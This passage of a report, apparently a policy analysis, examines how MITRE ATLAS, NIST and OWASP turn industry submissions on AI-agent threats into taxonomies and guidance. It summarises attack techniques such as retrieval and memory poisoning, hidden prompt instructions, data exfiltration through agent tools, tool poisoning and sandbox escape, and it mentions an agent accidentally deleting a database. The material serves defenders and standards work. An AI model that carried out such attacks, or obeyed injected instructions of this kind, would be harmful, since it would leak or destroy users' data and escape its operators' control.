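- **Reconnaissance:** the attacker finds out which documents the assistant searches.
- **Discovery:** the attacker learns which special characters and keywords the system uses.
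- **Resource Development:** the attacker writes the malicious instructions, and also text that a user's question is likely to retrieve. These are two techniques.
- **Persistence:** the attacker gets that text into the searchable documents.
- **Defense Evasion:** the attacker hides the instructions, disguises part of one document as a separate search result, and manipulates citations and other parts of the answer that make it look trustworthy. These are three techniques.

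This division helps defenders, who may be able to stop the fraud at any of these points. It also means one demonstration can produce many entries, so the number of techniques a company contributes is a poor measure of how much evidence it supplied.

The second batch was the first in ATLAS to focus on agents. Zenity lists 14 techniques and sub-techniques, including memory poisoning, changes to an agent's configuration and the theft of data through an agent's tools. MITRE listed 15 additions in that release, so all but one came from the collaboration, the exception being a form of prompt injection that waits for a trigger. MITRE also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation, so its name matches the vocabulary of the new entries.

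In the third batch, Zenity contributed techniques for collecting passwords through an agent's tools, poisoning the data those tools read, using the tools to destroy data, and baiting AI browsers into harmful clicks. The fifth technique, AI Service API, came from the SesameOp case, in which a backdoor received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API and so blended into ordinary AI traffic. Microsoft had published the research on SesameOp, and Zenity turned it into an ATLAS case study. Contributors can therefore help MITRE by converting other people's published research into the framework's format.

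### What MITRE changed

It is hard to tell from the published texts whether Zenity or MITRE wrote a particular passage. Zenity worked on the descriptions below with MITRE, then published them when it announced the additions, and MITRE has edited its records since. Wording found in both versions could have come from either organization, and any differences may be the result of later edits.

Some entries are nearly identical. The opening sentences on memory poisoning differ by one word, with Zenity saying that changes persist "to" future chat sessions and MITRE saying "across". MITRE then explains why the attack works. A user controls the assistant's memory through ordinary conversation, so an attacker who can inject text into the conversation can also write to the memory.

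Other entries changed in substance. In Zenity's description of data theft through an agent's tools (AML.T0086), an attacker uses prompts to make the agent send the data out, for example by email. MITRE's July text also covers malicious tools, and poisoned tools that change where a legitimate tool sends its data. In those cases, the attacker may not need to prompt the agent. At least part of this wording is later than the original entry, because it refers to a technique that MITRE created in March 2026.

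MITRE defined the technique of poisoning the data that tools read (AML.T0099) more precisely than Zenity had. Zenity's description covers malicious or inaccurate content placed on a victim's system, and adds that phishing can also poison an agent. MITRE limits the technique to data sources that an agent reaches through a tool, but includes outside services as well as the victim's own systems. MITRE also says which techniques cover similar cases. A case may belong under Drive-by Compromise if the agent reads a website that the attacker owns, and it belongs under AI Agent Tool Poisoning if the tool itself is malicious and alters its results.

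Working groups rarely do this adaptation themselves, because the entries in a threat list can overlap. ATLAS techniques need to be distinct enough that two analysts who see the same attack choose the same technique number.

MITRE also made smaller edits. It shortened "Citation Manipulation" to "Citations" and expanded the entry on hiding prompts, which had covered tricks with text such as tiny or invisible lettering, to include instructions concealed in images, audio files and encodings.

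Nobody has published a list of the proposals that MITRE left out. Its release notes record additions and changes, and in its first announcement Zenity said only that MITRE would consider the remaining techniques in the company's catalogue. An outsider could compare the two catalogues, but a technique missing from ATLAS might be one that MITRE refused, merged with another, postponed or never received.

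### The Secure AI project

Companies can also contribute as a group. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense started Secure AI in 2024 so that its members could strengthen ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter name 16 contributors to the phase that ended with the April 2026 release:

- **Banks:** Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered
- **Security companies:** AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet
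- **Technology, telecoms and consulting companies:** Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Sopra Steria and Verizon Business
- **Other industries:** HCA Healthcare and Siemens

This mix of companies differs from that of the vendor-heavy groups behind most threat lists. A bank mainly wants to know which attacks to prepare for, and has little to gain from listing a technique that matches a vendor's product.

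The project reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter do not say how many came from each company. They do not list Zenity as a contributor, but they do not say whether the total includes its entries, so adding Zenity's count to the total could count some techniques twice.

Secure AI also led MITRE to move ATLAS to monthly releases, and the project helped produce the first "rapid response report", a quick analysis of a major AI security incident. This was probably the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, dated 9 February 2026, which examined incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to AI Era, the investigation identified seven new techniques.

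MITRE created several agent-related records on 30 January, ten days before that report. One covers attackers who use a victim's agent as a channel for sending commands, and another covers escapes from the isolated environment an agent runs in. If these came from the OpenClaw work, MITRE was drafting techniques while it was still investigating, which is much faster than waiting for a company to write up the case and submit it.

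The project's emulation work may matter more in the long run, because outsiders can check a technique much more easily with a script than with a written description. The project produced scripts that let a security team stage a prompt injection against a company chatbot and choose which model to attack, and MITRE planned to release the code publicly.

### How fast ATLAS grew

ATLAS had 30 techniques in October 2021, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), and 66 when it took in Zenity's second batch. Over the next eight months, it added almost as many techniques as it had in the previous four years.

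The figures for November 2025 come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog. For May 2026, CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* and AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* both give 101 techniques. EC-Council gives 170, apparently because it also counts sub-techniques, of which there would be 69.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
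| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not stated | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The July 2026 total was probably still 101. MITRE had created three techniques since May, but one of them seems to have replaced three older entries on poisoned datasets, models and tools. The same data show at least seven new sub-techniques. Getting an exact figure requires counting the entries in MITRE's newest file, because secondary sources fall behind. For example, AI Era gives 84 techniques for the February 2026 release, the same number Vectra AI gives for November, although MITRE added techniques in between.

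Zenity's 31 entries make up about 18% of the May total. ATLAS's growth doesn't measure how quickly attackers invent new methods, because some of the additions in autumn 2025 were familiar techniques that MITRE carried over from ATT&CK. One is the theft of passwords stored by an operating system, which long predates AI agents.

### What entered ATT&CK in October 2026

ATT&CK has a stricter rule on evidence. MITRE's *Contribute* page for ATT&CK excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and methods that only red teams have used. A contributor must supply evidence that a real attacker used the technique, name the closest existing entries and explain how it differs from them. MITRE warns that it may not reply to every submission and says it often uses contributions to improve existing entries instead of creating new ones.

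Few of Zenity's contributions would meet ATT&CK's rule on their current ratings. In MITRE's July data, 26 of the 31 have the middle rating, "Demonstrated", and one has the lowest, "Feasible". Only four have the highest, "Realized": crafting malicious prompts, stealing data through an agent's tools, destroying data through them, and sending commands through an AI service. If ATLAS had used ATT&CK's rule from the start, it would probably have had no entry for memory poisoning in 2025.

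MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026, adding AI techniques to the part of the knowledge base that covers company networks. MITRE describes them as "AI-focused and AI-enabled", which includes both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. A report in the Japanese security press, 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, lists prompt injection and the removal of data by AI agents among the additions.

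The AI additions were probably few. The company-network part grew from 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in April, by MITRE's count, to 227 and 479 in October, a net gain of nine entries across all subjects. At least one of the additions that the Japanese report names, the theft of passwords created for a single application, is not specific to agents.

The two knowledge bases now overlap in subject matter, and differ more clearly in the evidence they require and in their pace.

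| | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Attacks on AI systems, including ordinary techniques used against them | Attacks on computer systems generally, now including some that involve AI |
| Minimum evidence | The technique worked in a research setting | A real attacker used it |
| Releases | Monthly | About every six months |

A working group with a convincing demonstration of a technique should therefore go to ATLAS first. It can approach ATT&CK later if someone documents an attacker using the technique. Security teams can also use this difference to set priorities, since a technique listed in ATT&CK has already been used in a real attack.

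### How much of the review outsiders can see

ATLAS accepted this material quickly compared with formal standards bodies. A typical ISO standard takes about three years, while Zenity's first techniques entered MITRE's data about five months after the company launched its catalogue. The interval for SesameOp can be measured more precisely because its starting date is exact. Microsoft published its SesameOp research on 3 November 2025, and MITRE's record for the resulting technique is dated 24 December, seven weeks later.

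These intervals only approximate MITRE's speed. Neither organization has published Zenity's submission dates, so some of the five months may have passed before MITRE saw the proposals. MITRE can also create entries before it releases them. Four of the techniques that Zenity announced as part of the first update of 2026 have a creation date of 25 November.

The public data list when MITRE created and last edited each record and how it rates the evidence, and anyone can compare two releases to see what changed. But the technique records don't include the contributor, the reviewer, the reason for accepting the entry, or whether anyone at MITRE repeated the attack. Zenity's credit appears in release notes and its own announcements, so a reader who opens the record for AML.T0080 can't tell that a company helped write it.

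Only one of Zenity's 31 records cites a source, Microsoft's report on SesameOp. Technique pages on the ATLAS website give readers some indirect evidence by showing examples from case studies. MITRE has provided better references for some newer entries. The three sub-techniques of tool poisoning it added in July 2026 each have at least one reference, and the one it rates "Realized" cites a report on a malicious email tool that secretly stole users' messages.

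Ratings also need to be kept up to date, and it's hard to tell how MITRE does this. AI Era reports that Microsoft confirmed memory poisoning "in the wild" in February 2026. If so, the technique may qualify as "Realized", and ASI06 could deserve a higher rating too. MITRE's July data still listed the technique as "Demonstrated". MITRE may have decided that the case didn't involve a threat actor, or it may not have reviewed the rating. There is no explanation in the record. AI Era also gets the names of two OWASP entries wrong, so its report isn't strong enough evidence to settle the matter.

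ATT&CK has more visible oversight than ATLAS. MITRE set up an independent advisory council in February 2026 to support ATT&CK's integrity and long-term future (MITRE, 2026). ATT&CK also names its contributors, including the 12 who helped with version 20.

ATLAS could make its review much easier to follow by adding a few fields to each record. The record for AML.T0080 would then list Zenity as a contributor, the date of its proposal, a link to the demonstration behind the rating, and whether anyone outside Zenity had repeated that demonstration. MITRE presumably had most of this information when it accepted the entry, so recording it would take an editor a few minutes.

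## How NIST turns outside input on AI agents into guidance

NIST usually writes a whole document and works outside material into its own text. This makes a single threat entry harder to trace from submission to publication than in ATLAS, where MITRE can add one technique without changing the rest of the knowledge base. An idea from OWASP's list could end up in a NIST document as half a sentence with a numbered reference or no credit.

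### From concept paper to final text

NIST has no single route for all its guidance, but a typical document goes through these stages:

1. NIST's staff publish a concept paper that sets out what they plan to write, and ask for views on the plan.
2. They may share an outline or a preliminary draft. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI, reached this stage in December 2025. NIST said the comments "will inform the initial public draft".
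3. They publish an initial public draft, with a deadline for comments.
4. The authors read the comments and revise the text. If the changes are large, NIST may publish another draft.
5. NIST's Editorial Review Board approves the final version.

Outsiders can see different things in this process than they can in ATLAS.

| | ATLAS | A NIST guidance document |
|---|---|---|
| What an outsider sends | One technique, mitigation or case study | Comments on a plan or a draft |
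| Who decides | MITRE's staff | The document's named authors, then an internal board |
| Credit | Release notes, for some contributors | Usually a general thank-you to commenters |
| What outsiders can compare | One monthly release with the next | The draft with the final text |
| How errors get fixed | In a later release, often within months | In a corrected file, or in the next edition |

Readers can learn little about how comments affected NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In the 2025 edition, Hamin and colleagues thank everyone who commented on the draft and call the comments and suggested references "essential to improving the document". They do not list the comments or explain which changes came from them. Even if a company's suggestion appears in the final text, another commenter may have suggested the same thing, or the authors may have already planned the change.

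Outsiders could learn more by requesting the comments. NIST warns in the 2025 edition that it may have to release them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. Comparing the comments with the draft and the final text would show which suggestions match the changes, but not the reasons for the changes.

After a comment period, NIST can reject a suggestion that most commenters support or accept one that only one person made, even though Hamin and colleagues describe its guidance as "consensus-created".

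### Seven years of one taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is the best test of its approach because the agency has published several versions since 2019. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was the first draft. Four of its five authors worked at MITRE, so the two organisations' work in this field was connected from the start.

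The comment period for that draft closed in January 2020, and the draft never became final. On 8 March 2023, NIST replaced it with a new draft by Oprea and Vassilev, who had no MITRE co-authors. NIST accepted comments on the new draft until 30 September. The agency wanted the long comment period to encourage extensive public involvement, Mitchell (2023) reported in *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing ‘adversarial machine learning’*.

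NIST published the guidelines in January 2024, more than four years after the first draft. It then published the 2025 edition, which it says it created "with input from industry and academia". The next draft appeared on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December.

The comment period shrank from 206 days in 2023 to 39 in 2026. A company with a policy department can respond in 39 days, but a volunteer working group that needs its members to agree on a response may struggle. Such a group could send a few specific corrections instead of a full review.

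### What the 2025 edition took from industry

The 2025 edition deals mainly with predictive AI (such as image classifiers) and generative AI, and has only a two-paragraph section on agents. In that section, Hamin and colleagues explain that attackers can hijack an agent to run code or steal data, and that security research on agents "is still in its early stages". OWASP had published its taxonomy of agent threats only a month earlier, and MITRE had not yet published most of its agent techniques.

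The paper cites industry material but does not adopt or adapt any working group's entry. It also does not map its attack classes to ATLAS.

| Industry or MITRE source | How the 2025 edition uses it |
|---|---|
| ATLAS as a whole | Cited |
| Four ATLAS mitigations | Cited as support for restricting how people can use a model |
| OWASP | No entry in the reference list |
| Security products from Meta, Arthur and Robust Intelligence | Cited as examples of tools that detect harmful inputs or outputs |
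| A demonstration by the security company PromptArmor | Cited as evidence for one class of attack |

The four ATLAS mitigations are to limit public information about a system, limit the release of model files, reveal less in a model's outputs, and restrict the number of queries. Hamin and colleagues mention each in a few words and refer the reader to MITRE. None of the four is specific to agents. Of about 450 references, five are to ATLAS and most are academic papers.

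Timing probably doesn't explain OWASP's absence, because OWASP published a list for LLM applications in 2023. The original research may have seemed more useful than a list that summarises it, but no reason is given, so this is a guess.

A working group that wants to influence NIST's taxonomy may do better to submit a documented demonstration of an attack than a finished list of threats. For example, the company PromptArmor and the researcher Kai Greshake showed that hidden instructions could make a writing assistant send a user's uploaded data to an attacker. Hamin and colleagues cite this demonstration in their description of "Compromising connected resources", an attack class with its own number in NIST's index.

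Hamin and colleagues cite the detection products much more cautiously, warning that such tools can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. NIST also states that naming a product does not mean recommending it.

### What is new in the November 2026 draft

The draft has a new number, Special Publication 2400-102, and concentrates on agents.

| | 2025 edition (AI 100-2) | November 2026 draft (SP 2400-102) |
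|---|---|---|
| Status | Final | Initial public draft |
| Focus | Predictive and generative AI | Attacks on agents, and mitigations |
| Index | Predictive and generative AI | A general index and a separate one for agents |
| Authors' employers | NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, the UK AI Security Institute | NIST, Northeastern University, ElevenLabs, the UK AI Security Institute |
| Stated method | Literature review, conversations with experts, the authors' research | Literature review, conversations with experts, research by NIST's experts |

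Hamin and four co-authors wrote the draft, and all five also worked on the 2025 edition. One of them, Alie Fordyce, has moved from Cisco to ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. The 2025 edition's sixth author, Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, is not listed on the draft. A company's employees can therefore shape NIST's text directly as co-authors, without submitting a comment. Cisco reasonably described the 2025 edition in the first person ("we expand on"), because two of its employees helped write it.

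The index matters to outsiders because it gives each item an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, said the index was added in 2025 to make precise references possible, help companies build products that check compliance, and prepare for software that can query the taxonomy. A separate index for agents extends these uses to threats that the 2025 edition covered only in passing.

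NIST has barely changed its method, although it is now applying it to a different subject. In its announcement, NIST describes an extensive literature review and conversations with experts, in nearly the same words that Hamin and colleagues used in 2025. NIST does not name the experts or any industry framework there. An OWASP member can best judge OWASP's influence by comparing the draft's agent index and references with OWASP's own entries. Similar names would not prove that influence, because both groups read the same research.

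### Where ASI06 would fit

The 2025 index has no single item for memory poisoning (OWASP's ASI06). Hamin and colleagues describe knowledge-base poisoning, in which one planted document can change a system's answers, but they treat it as a technique within indirect prompt injection and give it no number. In the section on agents, they mention memory only as a feature some agents have.

A commenter who wanted an entry for memory poisoning would have to describe it in NIST's terms. The 2025 edition classifies attacks in five ways, and ASI06 could fill them in like this:

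| NIST's classification | An illustrative answer for ASI06 |
|---|---|
| Type of AI system | Generative AI, used in an agent |
| Stage of the life cycle | Deployment, because the attacker changes stored content and not the training data |
| Attacker's goal | Mainly integrity, when the agent acts on a false memory. Also privacy, if the memory makes it leak data. |
| Attacker's capabilities | Placing text where the agent will read it, or writing to the memory store |
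| Attacker's knowledge | How the product saves and reloads memories, but not the model's internal workings |

NIST's index lists attacks by the attacker's goal, so the same attack can appear more than once. Indirect prompt injection, for example, appears under availability, integrity and privacy. NIST could also list ASI06 under both integrity and privacy with one identifier, without splitting it by goal. It would still have to separate false memories from poisoned documents if it wanted users to tell them apart.

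NIST could not take OWASP's whole list into the 2025 taxonomy in this way. Hamin and colleagues exclude failures without an attacker, which rules out the accidental form of Rogue Agents (ASI10). They also leave attacks that resemble ordinary hacking to other taxonomies. Stealing an agent's password would therefore probably be out of scope, though OWASP could count it under Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03).

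The best comment would combine this classification with the Gemini and MemoryTrap demonstrations and propose a sentence for the index. If the draft already has a suitable item, the commenter could instead check what it covers, for example whether it covers only poisoned content that lasts into another session.

### The overlays for agents

A taxonomy helps people name an attack. NIST plans to advise organisations on what to do about such attacks through a set of overlays to its control catalogue, SP 800-53. Many companies asked for these overlays in their answers to the January request for information.

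The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. In August 2025, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* invited the public to comment and to join discussions on Slack. NIST planned to work on one type of use at a time and aimed to release the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists two overlays for agents, one for a single agent and one for several agents working together. On 20 October 2026 both were still "proposed", as were three others for generative AI, predictive AI and AI developers. The only overlay text on the page was an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. The October update renamed the project COSIS to comply with the order on "super intelligence", but did not announce a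 new draft.

The sources that NIST names for the overlays are all its own:

- SP 800-53, the control catalogue
- SP 800-218A, on secure development of generative AI
- the draft of AI 800-1, on managing the misuse of powerful models
- the 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy

The page does not mention OWASP, ATLAS or any other industry source. Outsiders can still bring industry material to the Slack discussions, but these will leave less of a public record than a formal docket would.

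NIST's choice of sources makes the taxonomy especially important. The taxonomy's 2025 edition has only two paragraphs on agents, so NIST will presumably want to base an agent overlay on the new version once it is final. NIST also intends the taxonomy to inform other standards. A working group could therefore influence the overlays by commenting on the taxonomy now, before there is an agent overlay to comment on.

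In its January outline, NIST (2026) proposed to assume that an organisation already applies the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, and asked for alternatives. That baseline includes two of the controls that could support defences against ASI06, information flow enforcement (AC-4) and input validation (SI-10). If NIST makes the same assumption for agents, it can adjust these controls without first adding them.

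### The standards initiative and agent identity

NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative is a group of projects, not a standard, and its work falls into three areas. First, NIST supports industry-led standards by holding meetings and looking for gaps. Second, it works with developers to remove obstacles to shared agent protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols. Third, NIST does its own research on agent identity and agent security testing.

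When the initiative began, people could take part by answering the request for information, commenting on a paper about agent identity or signing up for meetings on particular sectors. The meetings could suit a hospital or bank that has practical experience but no threat list to submit.

The identity paper covered how an agent proves who it is (authentication) and what it may do (authorization). NIST staff later started a blog series on the subject, publishing the first post in August. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post, came out on 27 October and offers principles for building such systems.

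Blog posts let NIST share its thinking early and get reactions before it commits to a draft. But they are not a substitute for guidance, so an auditor cannot reasonably fail a company for departing from a blog post, and a supplier should not advertise "NIST compliance" based on one.

The OpenID Foundation's subgroup also made identity the main subject of its March filing. NIST was already asking for comments on its identity paper in February, weeks earlier, so the shared topic doesn't show that the filing led to the blog posts. The subgroup may have influenced the details, but NIST had chosen the topic independently.

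### The new risk management framework

On 9 December 2026, NIST asked for public comments on a draft of its new risk process, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. NIST does not mention agents in its one-sentence summary of the draft.

This draft framework could be the best place for threats that the attack taxonomy excludes, such as the accidental form of Rogue Agents (ASI10). A working group that wants NIST to address an agent accidentally deleting a database should therefore check the framework first and submit only cases that involve an attack to the taxonomy.

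In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

### NIST's dates beside OWASP's

OWASP published more finished documents on agents over the same period. *AI Security Moves to Blast Radius Containment* (Blake, 2026) dates OWASP's latest list for LLM applications to 4 August. The table also includes AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, which has its own list of agent risks.

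| Date | NIST | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tests of agent hijacking | – |
| February 2025 | – | Taxonomy of agent threats |
| March 2025 | Attack taxonomy, 2025 edition | – |
| August 2025 | Concept paper for the overlays (14 August) | – |
| December 2025 | Preliminary draft of the Cybersecurity AI Profile | Top 10 for agents, and version 1.1 of the threat taxonomy |
| January 2026 | Request for information, and outline of the predictive AI overlay (both 8 January) | – |
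| February 2026 | AI Agent Standards Initiative (17 February) | – |
| March 2026 | Request for information closes (9 March) | AIVSS version 0.8, by this month |
| April 2026 | Comments close on the identity paper (2 April) | – |
| May 2026 | Summary of the answers to the request, and workshop on incidents (14 May) | – |
| June 2026 | – | Maturity framework for agents |
| August 2026 | First blog post on agent identity | 2026 list for LLM applications (4 August) |
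| September 2026 | – | Agent Control Standard |
| October 2026 | Overlays renamed (20 October), second identity post (27 October) | – |
| November 2026 | Report on the incident workshop (2 November), draft attack taxonomy (9 November) | A new builder's guide is the latest agent document |
| December 2026 | Draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (9 December), taxonomy comments due (18 December) | – |

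NIST published a draft with an index of attacks on agents 21 months after OWASP's first taxonomy of agent threats and 11 months after its Top 10. These intervals don't show whether OWASP's work influenced NIST's. NIST could have begun its agent index before OWASP released the Top 10, and neither organisation has published enough about its drafting to establish whether that happened.

NIST's AI centre published its agent hijacking tests a month before OWASP published its taxonomy, so the agency does not always trail industry. It seems to move faster when a small team can run an experiment and report the result than when it has to fit new controls into a catalogue that many organisations already use.

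### Is NIST too slow?

The delay to the overlays is critics' clearest evidence. A company that deployed an agent in August 2025, when NIST published the concept paper, could have run it for over a year without an official outline of the controls for it. Some of the planned work also depended on staff or money NIST did not yet have. In its description of the overlay for developers, NIST said a mapping between its documents could help them, "resources pending".

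Even after broad consultation, a draft can leave gaps in its guidance on agents. The preliminary Cybersecurity AI Profile followed a year of work with more than 6,500 contributors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told the site that the draft still had no guidance for complex systems in which one AI directs another or an agent uses other AI tools. She was criticizing the draft's content, not the pace of the work, but companies that need this guidance still have to wait for it.

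One argument for taking time is that if companies build compliance products around the taxonomy's identifiers, as Vassilev hopes, a hasty change could force all of them to revise those products. Mistakes can also last. The web page for Hamin and colleagues' 2025 edition has a notice, dated 3 June 2025, of an error on one of the index pages, which NIST said it would correct in a future update or revision. An organisation that copied the index without reading the notice could have repeated the mistake in its own software.

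NIST needs to take even more care with defences than with names for attacks. Hamin and colleagues warn that new defences often look strong but fail against attacks their designers did not foresee. They recommend that researchers try to break their own defences before relying on them. NIST would do more harm by putting an ineffective defence into a control overlay than by listing an unusual attack in an index, because organisations would spend money on the defence and might stop looking for a better one.

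OWASP's faster pace also leaves its readers with overlapping lists. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) distinguishes the LLM list, which covers the model, from the agent list, which covers the actions a system carries out. But AIVSS has its own list of ten agent risks, which overlaps with the agent Top 10. The sixth risk in the 2025 version of AIVSS is "Agent Memory and Context Manipulation", and the sixth in the agent Top 10 is "Memory and Context Poisoning". OWASP ranks the AIVSS risks by experts' judgment of their severity, but it doesn't state what the order of the Top 10 means.

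On balance, NIST's slow pace is easier to justify for the taxonomy than for the overlays. Security teams can use ATLAS to name agent attacks while they wait for the taxonomy, but only NIST can publish an official overlay to its own catalogue. The agency could release an unfinished outline of an overlay for a single agent, as it did for predictive AI, with a few controls that assessors can already check. It could include separating memory between users now and leave out validating stored content until someone has tested it against determined attackers.

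## Commercial interests in the source material and how to limit their effect

Many of the people who write about threats to AI agents work for companies that sell agents or products to secure them. A standards body that refused their material would avoid some bias but lose much of the best evidence.

### Why standards bodies need companies

Companies usually see attacks first. Microsoft published the research on the SesameOp backdoor. When Cisco's researchers got hostile text into Claude Code's memory, only Anthropic could change how the product used that memory. NIST's staff can attack an agent in a test, but they can't read the logs of agents running in a bank or a hospital.

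Companies also write faster. Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam, who co-chairs OWASP's GenAI Security Project, says the project's "ability to move faster than traditional standards bodies" lets it give timely guidance. BriefGlance's *OWASP Expands AI Security Playbook for Autonomous Agentic Systems* (2026), which quotes him, is little more than a press release. But OWASP started work on agent threats before NIST did, which supports his claim.

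Companies also have to implement the standards, so their engineers can warn the standards body that a control would break a product. In February 2026, the European Commission made a similar argument about the EU's AI standards. It said that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that private organisations are the main users of those specifications.

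A commercial interest can make advice more accurate, because a vendor whose advice fails may lose customers to a competitor who points this out. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that the companies that answered NIST's request for information work at many layers of the market, including models, identity, cloud services and monitoring. They argue that no layer is concentrated enough for one company's preferences to define the framework. This is a good reply to the fear that one company will write NIST's guidance, but it is less reassuring about a single threat entry, which one vendor may have written alone.

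### How a seller's interest can shape an entry

Companies often recommend what they sell. Okta, which sells identity management, said in its answer to NIST that agents should have "first-class digital identities". Elastic, which sells security monitoring, proposed an "Agentic SOC", a security operations centre that learns how agents normally behave and isolates suspicious ones. Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, wanted people to approve important actions and described an agent renewing a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

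Vendors often build a product because the threat it addresses is real, so a reviewer should check whether an entry describes a harm or only the lack of a tool. For example, "The company has no runtime monitoring" describes a missing product, while "An agent sent customer records to an outside address for a week" describes a threat that the company could also address by narrowing the agent's permissions or blocking the address.

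An entry can also present a problem that developers could fix as the user's mistake. In OWASP's Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), a person approves a harmful action because the agent's explanation is convincing. But the developer decides how the agent explains its actions and whether the approval screen shows the actual payment. The OpenID Foundation's subgroup similarly emphasised people who lend agents their passwords, though some may have had no other way to give an agent access.

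Defenders of these entries can argue that users and their employers control many of the important settings and need advice about them. Some developers have also pointed out failures on their own side, as Anthropic and Microsoft did in comments to NIST on incident definitions. A standards body could clarify responsibility by adding a field for who can fix the problem. For memory poisoning (ASI06), the developer can change where memories go in the prompt, the company running the agent can separate its customers' memories, and the user can delete a false one.

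Omissions are harder to find because there is no text to review. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, which allows one failure in every 1,000 to 100,000 tasks. None of OWASP's ten entries is specifically about agents that make ordinary mistakes too often, and companies that sell agents have little reason to ask for one. OWASP could fairly answer that such mistakes are a quality problem rather than a security threat, and that anyone can propose an entry. But the people most likely to propose this one may not have the time, so a standards body should ask customers who buy agents what is missing.

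Finally, an entry can lead to costs that only large companies can afford. A control that costs every company $200,000 a year would take 10% of revenue from a company with $2 million in sales, but 0.002% from one with $10 billion. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the app developers' association ACT was the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly.

A small company's agent can do as much damage as a large company's, which is the usual defence, but a standards body can often specify the result and leave the method open. For example, it could require that one customer's memories never reach another customer, without requiring a separate virtual machine for each.

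Wallsten and Oh Lam worry more about NIST choosing one company's design. If NIST based its guidance on one vendor's system for agent identity, every other company would have to design its products to fit that system, and the vendor would gain a lasting advantage.

### When reviewers endorse their own work

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name 11 people on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's Top 10 for agents. Six worked for companies that sell AI or security products: two for Microsoft and one each for Cisco, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Zenity. Two came from Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The others were Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alejandro Saucedo of the Institute for Ethical AI, and the cybersecurity specialist Chris Hughes.

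Several of them also worked on the documents that readers might use to check OWASP's list. Vassilev and Cisco's Hyrum Anderson are two of the six people who wrote NIST's 2025 taxonomy. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, co-leads OWASP's AIVSS scoring system, and his company has contributed to 31 ATLAS entries.

Experts who contribute to more than one of these documents can improve all of them. Vassilev could tell OWASP what NIST means by indirect prompt injection before OWASP published a conflicting definition. Bargury could point out that two lists had given the same attack different names. Groups that never spoke to each other would contradict each other more often, and companies would have to sort out the differences.

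Agreement between documents is not independent confirmation when the same experts worked on them. Memory poisoning appears in ATLAS, AIVSS and OWASP's Top 10, but Zenity worked on the ATLAS entry, and its technology chief co-leads AIVSS and reviewed the Top 10. Researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on products from Google and Anthropic, which is better evidence that the threat is real than its appearance in three lists.

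Statisticians have a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If *n* reviewers score a threat's severity, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as that of this many independent reviewers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 11 reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of reviewers is 11 / 6, or about 1.8. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces it to 5.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for OWASP's board, so these values are only illustrations. Reviewers who read the same research and attend the same conferences probably share some errors.

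Evidence of adoption can also be circular. As evidence of the initiative's influence, Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention that Microsoft and AWS refer to OWASP's threat taxonomy or build it into products. Both companies had staff on the review board. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also report that GoDaddy, which sells domain names, had put OWASP's proposal for an agent naming service into operation. GoDaddy later recommended a domain-based naming service to NIST. If NIST adopted the idea, OWASP could cite NIST as further support, even if no one had shown that the service makes agents safer.

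BriefGlance makes a similar mistake when it says that larger security companies bought five of the OWASP project's former sponsors and calls this a "powerful validation" of the project's influence. The purchases show that the buyers valued those companies, but they are not evidence that the threats OWASP lists are real or well described. They also show how much money can depend on which threats the industry takes seriously.

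### How much of ATLAS came from one company

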